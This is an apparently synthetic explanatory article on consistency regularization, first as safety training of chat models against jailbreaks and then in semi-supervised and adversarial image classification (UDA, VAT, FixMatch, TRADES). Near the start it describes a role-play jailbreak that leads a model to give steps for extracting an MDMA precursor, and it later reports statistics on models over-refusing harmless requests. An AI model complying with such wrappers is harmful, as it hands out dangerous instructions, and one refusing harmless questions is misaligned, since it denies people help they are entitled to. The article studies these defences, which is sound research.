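# Consistency regularization as a safety training method and its capability costs

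## What a consistency loss is and how its costs are measured

Consistency regularization is a family of training methods that teach a machine-learning model to respond similarly to two versions of the same input. Researchers first used it on classifiers, altering an image or a sentence without changing its meaning and penalizing the model if its prediction changed. Safety researchers have since applied it to chat models, usually to make them keep refusing a request when it is disguised. The same training can also make a model refuse harmless questions or perform worse on ordinary tasks, and the size of these effects depends on details of the loss that are easy to overlook.

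Suppose a user asks a chat model how to extract the raw material for MDMA from a plant, and the model declines. The user then puts the same request inside a role-play in which the model must be a cocky genius on Quora who never starts a reply with "I can't", and the model writes out the steps. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) includes this role-play text among its sample prompts. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The request alone is called the clean prompt, and the request with the role-play added is called the wrapped prompt.

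A consistency loss is a training penalty on the difference between a model's responses to a clean prompt and to a wrapped prompt, which disguises the same request. The difference is large at first because the model refuses the clean prompt but gives instructions in response to the wrapped one. Training adjusts the model's weights until it refuses both. Nobody has to write the refusal, because the model already produces it for the clean prompt. The method's weakness is that it assumes good behaviour on the clean prompt. A model that answers the clean prompt will learn to answer the wrapped one just as reliably.

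### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, whose experiments come much later in this story, write the objective in a form that covers nearly every method of this kind:

L = E[ d( f(x, t1), f(x, t2) ) ]

Here x is an input, and t1 and t2 are two perturbations of it, one of which may leave it unchanged. The function f is whatever the researcher measures in the model, such as its next-word probabilities or internal activations. d is the distance between the two resulting values of f, and E is the average over inputs and perturbations.

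The formula leaves open the choice of distance, perturbation set and anchor. The distance, covered in the next part of this section, determines which mismatches are penalized most. The perturbation set contains the alterations that should leave the response unchanged. In safety work, it amounts to a description of the attacker. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes this point explicitly and replaces jailbreak text with other perturbations, including long conversations in which the user rejects every answer.

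Both readings in the formula depend on the weights being trained, so a model could lower the loss by changing either one. For example, it could start answering the plain request instead of learning to refuse the jailbreak version. Researchers therefore usually choose one reading as the anchor, which the other is trained to match. They either treat the anchor as a constant when computing gradients, which is called a stop-gradient, or take it from a frozen earlier copy of the model. For jailbreaks, the anchor is normally the earlier model's response to the clean prompt, though f may also select an internal state.

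Even with a frozen anchor, a model can reach a low loss by learning the wrong behaviour. If every clean prompt in the training data is a harmful request that the model refuses, then a model that refuses everything fits the anchor about as well as one that has learned to ignore role-play framing. To prevent this, some training runs add a retain set of harmless prompts on which the model has to keep its earlier behaviour or give good answers. Checking whether this worked requires tests outside the training data.

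### KL divergence and its two directions

When f gives a probability distribution over responses, the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over responses y,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, over responses drawn from P, of how much less likely each response is under Q than under P, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so there are two possible losses.

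Forward KL, KL(anchor || model), penalizes the model most for giving low probability to outputs the anchor often produces, and it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an output the anchor sometimes produces. Reverse KL, KL(model || anchor), penalizes the model most for producing outputs the anchor rarely produces.

The direction of the KL divergence also determines which model's responses are used in training. Forward KL averages over the anchor's responses, so a team can generate and store them beforehand. Reverse KL averages over the responses of the model being trained, which keep changing, so calculating it exactly requires fresh samples throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning on text sampled from the anchor is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, because its standard loss, cross-entropy, differs from forward KL only by a term that depends on the anchor alone and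 that training cannot change.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, and in natural logarithms it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. A single response to which one distribution assigns almost no probability therefore cannot make the loss arbitrarily large, whereas it can with KL divergence in either direction.

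An example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a wrapped harmful request has only three possible responses: a short refusal, a refusal with an explanation, and a harmful answer. Two trained models, A and B, deviate from the anchor in different ways.

| | Short refusal | Explained refusal | Harmful answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
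| Anchor | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Model A has collapsed onto the short refusal. It is slightly safer than the anchor but much more monotonous. Model B has kept both kinds of refusal but gives a harmful answer four times in ten. B scores much better under forward KL, while A scores slightly better under reverse KL.

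The individual terms explain why. Nearly all of A's forward KL comes from the explained refusal, which the anchor gives 45% of the time and A gives 3% of the time. That term is 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.03), or about 1.22, and the other terms partly offset it. The term for B's harmful answers is negative, about −0.10, so they raise B's forward KL only by taking probability away from the refusals. In reverse KL, the same harmful answers contribute 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.05), or about 0.83, which is most of the total. Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks A and B the same way as forward KL in this case, so symmetry alone does not protect against leaks.

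Reverse KL is not always the safe choice, because whether it is lower for A than for B depends on how rarely the anchor itself gives the harmful answer. If 0.05 of the anchor's probability moves from the explained refusal to the harmful answer, so that the anchor gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, reverse KL becomes about 0.48 for A and 0.31 for B. Both directions of KL are then lower for B, the model that leaks.

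The direction of the loss matters only when the model can't match the anchor exactly. The match is normally imperfect with large language models, for instance because training is short, adjusts only a small part of the network, or has to cover more kinds of wrapper than the model can handle the same way. If the model does match the anchor exactly, the loss is zero in either direction, and the model also inherits the anchor's 5% of harmful answers.

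### Measuring robustness

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under attack. A lower rate is safer. A judge, usually another language model, labels each response as a successful or failed attack.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it gets at each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single response. A request that works 1% of the time on one try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is little evidence of which attack is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat each request fifty times at a high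 sampling temperature, without a jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

The judge adds its own error. In another of their examples, two systems both fail half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The reported failure rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and towards "safe" on the other. Such errors are a particular worry for safety training, which changes how a model phrases things and may make its responses unlike any the judge has seen. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two popular judges over more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25% on particular attacks. They recommend that anyone proposing a new defence check a sample of perhaps a hundred verdicts by hand.

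### Measuring over-refusal

Consistency training most directly risks over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) points to medical, legal and mental-health questions, where refusals do the most harm to people who have nowhere else to ask.

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of the tests in common use. It contains 250 handwritten safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, for example by asking how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, because a model that complies with everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Annotators sort the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused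 another 21.6%.

Those questions are mostly too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, noted that Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all of them properly, and built a much larger test by machine. A language model wrote toxic prompts and rewrote them into harmless ones that still sound risky, and three other models voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus 600 toxic ones as a control. A hard subset of about 1,000 contains prompts that several of the leading models refused. The test's weak point is its labelling, because some of the prompts are ambiguous, according to Beyer and colleagues. One example is a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, so that the user can understand the warning signs. The hard subset probably has a higher share of ambiguous prompts, because it was selected for prompts that good models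 refuse.

XSTest is still useful, though, because models can do badly on it just after safety fine-tuning. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 8B model fully complied with only 30% of the safe questions after ordinary supervised safety training, although the models in that study had complied readily before the training.

The benign part of WildJailbreak, a dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), may be the most informative test for consistency training. Its 250 test prompts are written like jailbreaks, with role-play, invented rules and odd framings, but ask for nothing harmful. A model that has seen such wrappers only around harmful requests may learn to treat the wrapper itself as a reason to refuse, instead of ignoring it. XSTest cannot detect this because its questions are single plain sentences.

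An experiment in the same work shows that XSTest can miss a large increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a model on general instructions plus the harmful half of their data, without the harmless counterparts. It refused 10.0% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 8.8% for a model trained on both halves. On the benign WildJailbreak prompts, the rates were 54.4% and 1.6%.

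These benchmarks all score each prompt separately. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they therefore miss whether a small rewording flips a model from answering to refusing. The omission is odd because consistency methods are meant to make a model respond the same way to different versions of a prompt.

### Measuring ability and the quality of answers

Researchers measure general ability with separate tests, most commonly MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For reasoning, they add tests such as GSM, which consists of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard. A drop on such tests after safety training is sometimes called a safety tax. Ability tests and over-refusal tests cannot replace each other. Almost nothing in MMLU looks dangerous, so a model can refuse half of all innocent role-play requests and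 keep its MMLU score. Beyer and colleagues complain that many papers on defences report ability scores but leave out over-refusal.

Over-refusal tests have the reverse limitation, because a model that still answers, but vaguely or wrongly, would score as well as before. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues say their own refusal tests record whether the model refused, "not the quality of its answers".

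Refusal rates are also a poor measure of how well a model handles harmful requests. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares a model given refusal training with one trained to help as much as it safely could. Human reviewers scored the first model 0.87 for safety and the second 0.90, and found the second much more helpful. Counting refusals would have hidden this difference or made the second model look worse.

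*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Across 21 open models, it found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it produces unsafe content for toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused about 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and still produced unsafe output for about 12% of the toxic ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both rates were below 1%.

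This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.89 between over-refusal and the rejection of toxic prompts across 32 models. The difference is probably partly because they measured both by counting refusals. A model that refuses readily will refuse more of everything, so the correlation reflects its general tendency to refuse more than the safety of the answers it does give. The sets of models also differ, and several in the later audit produce almost no unsafe content, which leaves little variation to correlate. Within a single training run, the two ways of scoring safety can agree well. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that unsafe-content and refusal rates on harmful prompts moved closely together from epoch to epoch, as long as the training data changed the model's behaviour enough to measure.

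### Comparing methods

Refusing more prompts lowers a model's attack success rate, even if the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, if a model that fulfils 60% of harmful requests under attack and answers 96% of harmless ones is made to refuse half of all prompts at random, its attack success rate falls to 30% and its compliance with harmless requests falls to 48%. A training method should be credited with improving robustness only if it does better than random refusal, which can't be determined from the attack success rate alone.

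Most methods also have a setting, such as the weight of the loss or the learning rate, that trades safety against helpfulness. *BSO* (2026), a paper on preference training, reports that setting its penalty weight too low leaves unsafe responses in place, while setting it too high reduces helpfulness. Each method therefore produces a curve, and a published result is usually one point on it. Two points from different methods may lie on the same curve. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), every training configuration fell near a single line along which safety decreased as helpfulness increased (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only moved the model to another point on that line.

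How researchers choose which run to report also matters. Irpan and colleagues choose runs by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, and mention that other settings of the same method gave smaller safety gains with a smaller loss of helpfulness. A harmonic mean is a reasonable way to choose one run, but it can give nearly the same score to very different models. A model that resists 97% of attacks and answers 75% of harmless prompts scores about 0.85, as does a model with 85% on both measures.

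It is fairer to plot the whole curve for each method, or to tune the methods until they answer the same share of harmless prompts and then compare attack success. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which optimizes safety instructions, comes close to the second approach. It keeps only checkpoints whose over-refusal rose by at most 1.5 percentage points on the data used for selection. On fresh prompts, the best checkpoint cut attack success from 13.8% to 9.1%, while over-refusal rose from 19.6% to 20.9%.

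It is also hard to show on a small test that two methods have equal compliance rates. Irpan and colleagues measured over-refusal on 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. With 86 prompts and a true compliance rate of 75%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about nine points in either direction, so two methods with similar XSTest scores may have quite different true rates.

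## Unsupervised Data Augmentation: consistency on unlabelled examples

Before applying consistency losses to safety, researchers used them to train classifiers when labels were scarce. Labelling takes human work, while unlabelled reviews and photographs are plentiful, so semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A consistency loss can use the unlabelled examples because it compares two predictions with each other and needs no correct answer.

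Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) introduced UDA, one of the best-known methods of this kind, in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*. Consistency training appeared to have no drawbacks in their results, since error rates fell on every benchmark they tried. The error rate measures the ability that matters for a classifier, so no separate quality, such as helpfulness, could suffer.

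### The loss

UDA minimizes the sum of two terms:

L = E[ −ln p(y* | x) ] + λ E[ KL( p̃(y | u) || p(y | û) ) ]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a labelled example x with correct label y*. In the second, u is an unlabelled example, û is an altered, or augmented, version of it, and p̃ is the same network as p but with a stop-gradient. The weight λ was 1 in most experiments. Xie and colleagues write the second term as a cross-entropy, which is equivalent for training.

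The anchor here is the model's current prediction on the unaltered example, so it changes throughout training, unlike a response stored from a frozen earlier copy of the model. It can improve as the model learns from the labelled examples, but it can also get worse.

A classifier that assigns every example its correct label with certainty has zero loss on both terms, as long as û has the same correct label as u. The consistency term therefore never conflicts with the task if the augmentation preserves the label, which is the main reason to expect no drop in capability. However, a classifier that labels every review positive is also perfectly consistent, and only the loss on labelled examples penalises it.

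### Back-translation and RandAugment

Earlier methods mostly altered inputs with random noise or small shifts. Xie and colleagues used larger alterations that had already worked well in supervised training.

For text, they mainly used back-translation, which paraphrases a passage by translating it into another language and back. They translated from English to French and back, sampling words at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Raising the sampling temperature makes the paraphrases more varied. At 0 they were valid but identical, and at 1 they were very diverse but "barely readable". Temperatures between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best. Back-translation gives little control over which words are kept, so for sorting articles by topic the researchers instead replaced uninformative words and kept the keywords.

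For images, Unsupervised Data Augmentation used RandAugment, which picks operations at random from a standard list, such as rotating the image, shearing it or changing its contrast. The paper's version chose two operations at a time from fifteen, with random strengths. Because the choice is random, there is no need to search for a good combination using labelled data.

### One film review in a training step

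Suppose the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and an unlabelled review reads "The plot creaks, but I haven't laughed this hard in years." Back-translation might turn it into "The story is shaky, but it's been years since I laughed so much." The probabilities below are invented, but the two settings are the ones Xie and colleagues used for small images.

1. The model reads the original review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.85.
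2. Confidence masking drops any example whose highest probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, this review stays in.
3. Sharpening makes the anchor more decisive. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. With τ = 0.4, the anchor's probability for "positive" rises from 0.85 to about 0.99.
4. The model reads the paraphrase and gives "positive" only 0.60. The cross-entropy is −0.987 ln 0.60 − 0.013 ln 0.40, or about 0.52.
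5. The update raises the probability of "positive" for the paraphrase. Its push on the model's score for "positive" is proportional to the gap between anchor and prediction, which is 0.39 here and would have been 0.25 without sharpening.

In the same training step, the model also trains on a batch of labelled reviews, but it isn't given the label for this review, which is positive. If it had predicted negative at step 1 with equal confidence, the update would have been just as strong in the wrong direction.

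### Results in 2019

The text experiments started from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. In the strongest version, the researchers began by training BERT further on unlabelled text from the same domain as the task. The table gives error rates for that version with and without UDA, next to those for BERT trained on the full labelled dataset.

| Dataset | Labels used | Without UDA | With UDA | Fully labelled BERT (labels) |
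|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, two classes | 20 | 6.50% | 4.20% | 4.51% (25,000) |
| Yelp, two classes | 20 | 2.94% | 2.05% | 1.89% (560,000) |
| Amazon, two classes | 20 | 12.17% | 3.50% | 2.63% (3.6 million) |
| Yelp, five classes | 2,500 | 32.39% | 32.08% | 29.32% (650,000) |
| Amazon, five classes | 2,500 | 37.32% | 37.12% | 34.17% (3 million) |

The IMDb result attracted the most attention, because a model trained with UDA on 20 labelled reviews did better than one trained on 25,000. Much of the gain came from extra training on unlabelled film reviews, which cut the large BERT model's error from 11.72% to 6.50% without UDA. On the five-class tasks, UDA helped weaker models a great deal but added almost nothing to the strongest one.

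On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, UDA reached 5.43% error with 250 labels and 4.32% with 4,000. The same network reached 5.36% error when trained on all 50,000 labels with simple cropping and flipping, and 4.23% with RandAugment. With a tenth of the labels on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, UDA raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78%.

These gains depended partly on the implementation. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) reran UDA in their own code and got an error of 8.82% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, though their result was much closer to the original with 4,000. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) warns that researchers may tune their settings on a validation set much larger than the labelled training set. A user with only 20 labels couldn't do this, which is a reason to discount results with very few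 labels more generally.

### How much the augmentation matters

Xie and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed only the augmentation. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 10.94% with cropping and flipping, 5.43% with Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and 4.32% with RandAugment. With all 50,000 labels, the same augmentations gave 5.36%, 4.42% and 4.23%. The choice of augmentation mattered far more when the model had to rely on consistency.

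The methods ranked in the same order on text. On five-class Yelp reviews, a network without pre-training had an error of 50.80% with labelled examples alone, 43.38% when UDA replaced words at random, and 41.35% when it used back-translation. But the 41.35% result also depended on holding back labelled examples that the model already classified confidently, to stop it from memorizing them. Without this technique, the error was 50.81%, so the consistency loss apparently gave no benefit by itself.

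The amount of unlabelled data mattered too. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, cutting the unlabelled images from 50,000 to 5,000 raised the error rate from 5.43% to 35.41%.

### The label-preservation assumption

Xie and colleagues explain the gain with a graph. Each possible example is a point, and a line joins two points if the augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentations never change the correct label, every connected group of points has a single label, and one labelled example is enough to settle the whole group. For k equally common groups and m randomly drawn labelled examples, the share of new examples whose label remains unknown is

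(1 − 1/k)^m

With 20 randomly chosen labels, the chance that a group contains no labelled example is about 12% if there are 10 equal-sized groups and 82% if there are 100. More varied augmentations connect more examples, leaving fewer groups and reducing the need for labels.

The argument fails if even one line joins points with different labels, because the two groups then merge. Suppose back-translation turns "hardly a dull moment" into "a hard, dull moment". This changes praise into a complaint, but the loss trains the model to label both positive. The model may then learn to ignore the words that distinguish praise from complaint. The consistency loss falls as this happens, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

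Xie and colleagues acknowledge that more varied augmentations are more useful but also more likely to change the label. This tradeoff may partly explain the small gains on five-class reviews, since a paraphrase can more easily turn a four-star review into a five-star one than turn praise into complaint. The researchers mention only the greater difficulty of these tasks.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how badly this can go wrong in adversarial robustness, where researchers train classifiers to keep the same prediction under any sufficiently small change to an image. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and overly robust models still classified it as a 3. For 87% of test images, one model's prediction was correct and mathematically guaranteed to stay the same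 under any change within a set limit. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, the model's predictions matched human labels only 12% of the time, because the guarantee still held but the correct answer had changed.

They also proved that the problem has no easy general solution, because a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Choosing a safe perturbation set therefore requires some knowledge of the task. In safety training, the equivalent mistake is to include a wrapper that changes what the user is really asking for, and therefore the right response.

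Average accuracy can hide smaller violations. According to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Balestriero and colleagues found that even cropping and colour changes can make an ImageNet classifier better on some classes and worse on others. Averages can hide over-refusal in the same way.

### Virtual adversarial training

UDA picks its alterations at random. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, first described, looks for the small change that affects the model's prediction most. The fuller account by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, defines the perturbation as

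r* = argmax KL( p̃(y | x) || p(y | x + r) ), with the length of r at most ε

Training then reduces this KL divergence at r*. As before, the anchor is the current prediction with a stop-gradient, and the divergence is forward KL. The method is called "virtual" because the search needs no label. TRADES, a later method, combines a similar worst-case search with labelled images.

An exact search would be too slow, so VAT approximates it. At r = 0, the two predictions are identical and their divergence is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. VAT therefore takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and scales it to length ε. One round was enough, and two or four rounds gave no improvement on CIFAR-10.

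Choosing the worst direction reduced the error with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels from 18.56% with random perturbations to 14.87% with VAT. Accuracy also depended on the perturbation size ε. The best value on CIFAR-10 produced images that were almost unrecognizable, and larger values led the model to treat unnatural images as equivalent, which somewhat reduced its accuracy.

### FixMatch

FixMatch, the method of Sohn and colleagues, uses a different anchor. The model first predicts the class of a lightly altered image, flipped or slightly shifted. If its highest probability is at least 0.95, FixMatch turns the prediction into a hard label, or pseudo-label, which gives that class a probability of 1 and all others 0. It then trains the model to predict the pseudo-label on a heavily altered version of the same image. If the highest probability is below 0.95, FixMatch leaves the image out of the consistency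 loss at that step.

The divergence is still forward KL, but with a hard label it reduces to −ln p(c | û), where c is the chosen class. The film review above would have had no effect under FixMatch, because its probability of 0.85 is below the threshold. If the probability had been 0.96, the anchor would have become exactly 1.

The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, using error rates from Sohn and colleagues' tests.

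| Method | Anchor | Divergence | Perturbation set | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | Current prediction | Forward KL | Worst small change to the pixels | 36.03% |
| UDA | Current prediction, sharpened if confident | Forward KL | Random strong augmentations | 8.82% |
| FixMatch | Hard label from a confident prediction | Forward KL to a hard label | Random strong augmentations | 5.07% |

When Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's strong augmentation with VAT's perturbations, the error rose from 5.07% to 32.26%, close to that of VAT itself. This suggests that most of the difference between VAT and FixMatch on this benchmark comes from the perturbations. The hard label accounts for much less of it, since sharpened predictions worked about as well when a confidence threshold was used.

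The two inputs being compared also need different levels of augmentation. When both were strongly augmented, training diverged early. When both were only weakly augmented, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. The model has to be able to classify the anchor input correctly, but it learns little unless the other input is harder.

### Confirmation bias and confidence thresholds

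Even if every augmentation preserves the label, the anchor can be wrong. For example, the model might confidently classify the sarcastic review "Two hours I will never forget, however hard I try" as positive. The consistency term then trains it to classify the paraphrase as positive too. Both predictions come from the same weights, so the update will probably also make the next anchor for the original review more confidently wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement of the model's own errors confirmation bias.

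Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, warned that a consistency term with too much weight can outweigh the labelled examples and stop the model from learning anything new. To address this, they improved the targets the model is trained to match by taking them from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the model's recent weights. With 250 labels on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this reduced the error from 9.69% to 4.35%. They also found that squared error worked better than KL divergence as the distance measure in their setting, so KL was not an obvious choice at the time.

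Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured confirmation bias in a method that trains a model directly on its own predictions. The model became much more confident in its wrong predictions during training. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 11.40%, but with 500 it was 52.44%. They then blended pairs of images and their labels, which discourages overconfidence, and put at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. This reduced the 500-label error to 13.68%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that extra pseudo-labels help most early in training.

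UDA could fail when it had very few labels. On SVHN with four labels per class, Sohn and colleagues measured an average error of 52.63% for UDA, with a standard deviation of about 20 points across five selections of labelled images. Training on the labelled images alone, with RandAugment, gave 52.68%, so consistency training on tens of thousands of unlabelled images brought almost no average gain.

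A confidence threshold reduces confirmation bias by leaving out the predictions most likely to be wrong. Sohn and colleagues varied FixMatch's threshold on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

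Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 nearly halved the share of wrong pseudo-labels and lowered the test error. Raising it further removed more wrong pseudo-labels but also more useful images, and the error stopped falling. The differences between the highest thresholds are too small to be very informative, though, because they come from a single set of labels.

A threshold selects pseudo-labels by confidence, which is only a rough guide to correctness. With a threshold of 0.95, which kept only pseudo-labels with at least 95% confidence, about one in 29 was still wrong at the end of training. Confirmation bias raises the model's confidence in its errors, so a mistake that the threshold excludes early may pass it later. Consistency training can reinforce a language model's bad behaviour in a similar way.

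## TRADES: consistency under worst-case image perturbations

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which uses a consistency loss to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples. Like virtual adversarial training, TRADES searches for the small change that most affects the model's prediction, then trains the model to keep its prediction stable under that change.

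Unlike consistency training in Unsupervised Data Augmentation, which lowered error rates, TRADES raises the error rate on ordinary images. When TRADES replaced normal training, a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 95.29% to 84.92%, but the network could then classify more than half of them correctly under attack.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues start from a binary classifier that predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of a score f(x). The natural error, R_nat, is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier mislabels. The robust error, R_rob, is the share of examples x for which it mislabels at least one input x′ within distance ε of x, including x itself.

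An example can add to the robust error in two ways. Either the classifier is already wrong on x, or it is right on x but wrong on some x′ nearby, which means that its decision boundary passes within ε of x. No example can do both, so

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

where the boundary error, R_bdy, is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary.

This split shows why a consistency loss can help. If the classifier is right on x and wrong on x′, its two predictions must differ. The boundary error is therefore at most the share of examples whose prediction changes somewhere within distance ε, and checking for a change doesn't require labels. The bound is loose because it also counts prediction changes on examples the classifier already gets wrong, where consistency means keeping the wrong answer.

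Zhang and colleagues use an artificial example to show how far the two errors can conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive, so every input is within ε of one with the opposite label.

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that labels every input correctly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
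| Classifier that always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The constant classifier has the lower robust error, although it has learned nothing about the inputs.

### The loss

Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute. For binary classifiers and a suitable substitute φ, such as the logistic loss, Zhang and colleagues proved that

R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ − R*_φ ) + E[ max φ( f(x′) f(x) / λ ) ]

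Here R*_nat is the lowest achievable natural error, R_φ is the average substitute loss on clean examples, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess error. The last term takes the worst x′ within ε of each x and is large when f(x′) and f(x) have opposite signs. The paper also proves that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions.

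For several classes, the training loss becomes

L = E[ −ln p(y | x) + β max KL( p(· | x) || p(· | x′) ) ]

The first term of the TRADES loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image, and the second is the largest KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, balances the two. Zhang and colleagues call this extension to several classes a heuristic, since their proofs cover only the binary case.

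### One training step

Each step of TRADES first attacks the current model and then updates it. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the attack may change each value by at most 0.031, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

1. The model computes class probabilities for the clean image x.
2. As in virtual adversarial training, the search starts a tiny random step away from x, where the gradient is not zero.
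3. The search calculates how the divergence changes with each pixel value and shifts every value by 0.007 in the direction that increases it. It pulls back any value that has moved more than 0.031 from the original. It does this ten times.
4. The resulting image x′ stays fixed while the optimizer updates the model's weights to reduce the whole loss, including the divergence between the predictions for x and x′.

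The search in steps 2 and 3 is called the inner maximization, and step 4 is called the outer minimization. Ten search steps may not find the worst change, so the true maximum can be higher than the loss the model trains on. The search also slows training. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### The price on CIFAR-10

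Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for each value of β they tested. They measured natural accuracy (on unaltered images) and robust accuracy (under a 20-step attack).

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

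As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of natural accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 5.3. In the last step, from 4 to 5, natural accuracy falls by three times as much as robust accuracy rises.

A larger network, WRN-34-10, reached 88.64% natural and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Raising β from 1 to 6 increased natural error from 11.36% to 15.08% but reduced boundary error from 39.50% to 28.31%. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model to give the correct label for the perturbed image, reached 87.30% natural and 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES at β = 1 was better on both measures, so ordinary adversarial training did not achieve the best available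 trade-off between them.

The perturbation set matters even more than the weight. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that compares predictions on a clean image with those on a copy containing random noise. This barely reduced natural accuracy, which was 94.64%, but it gave practically no protection against an attacker who chooses the noise, with robust accuracy of 0.15%.

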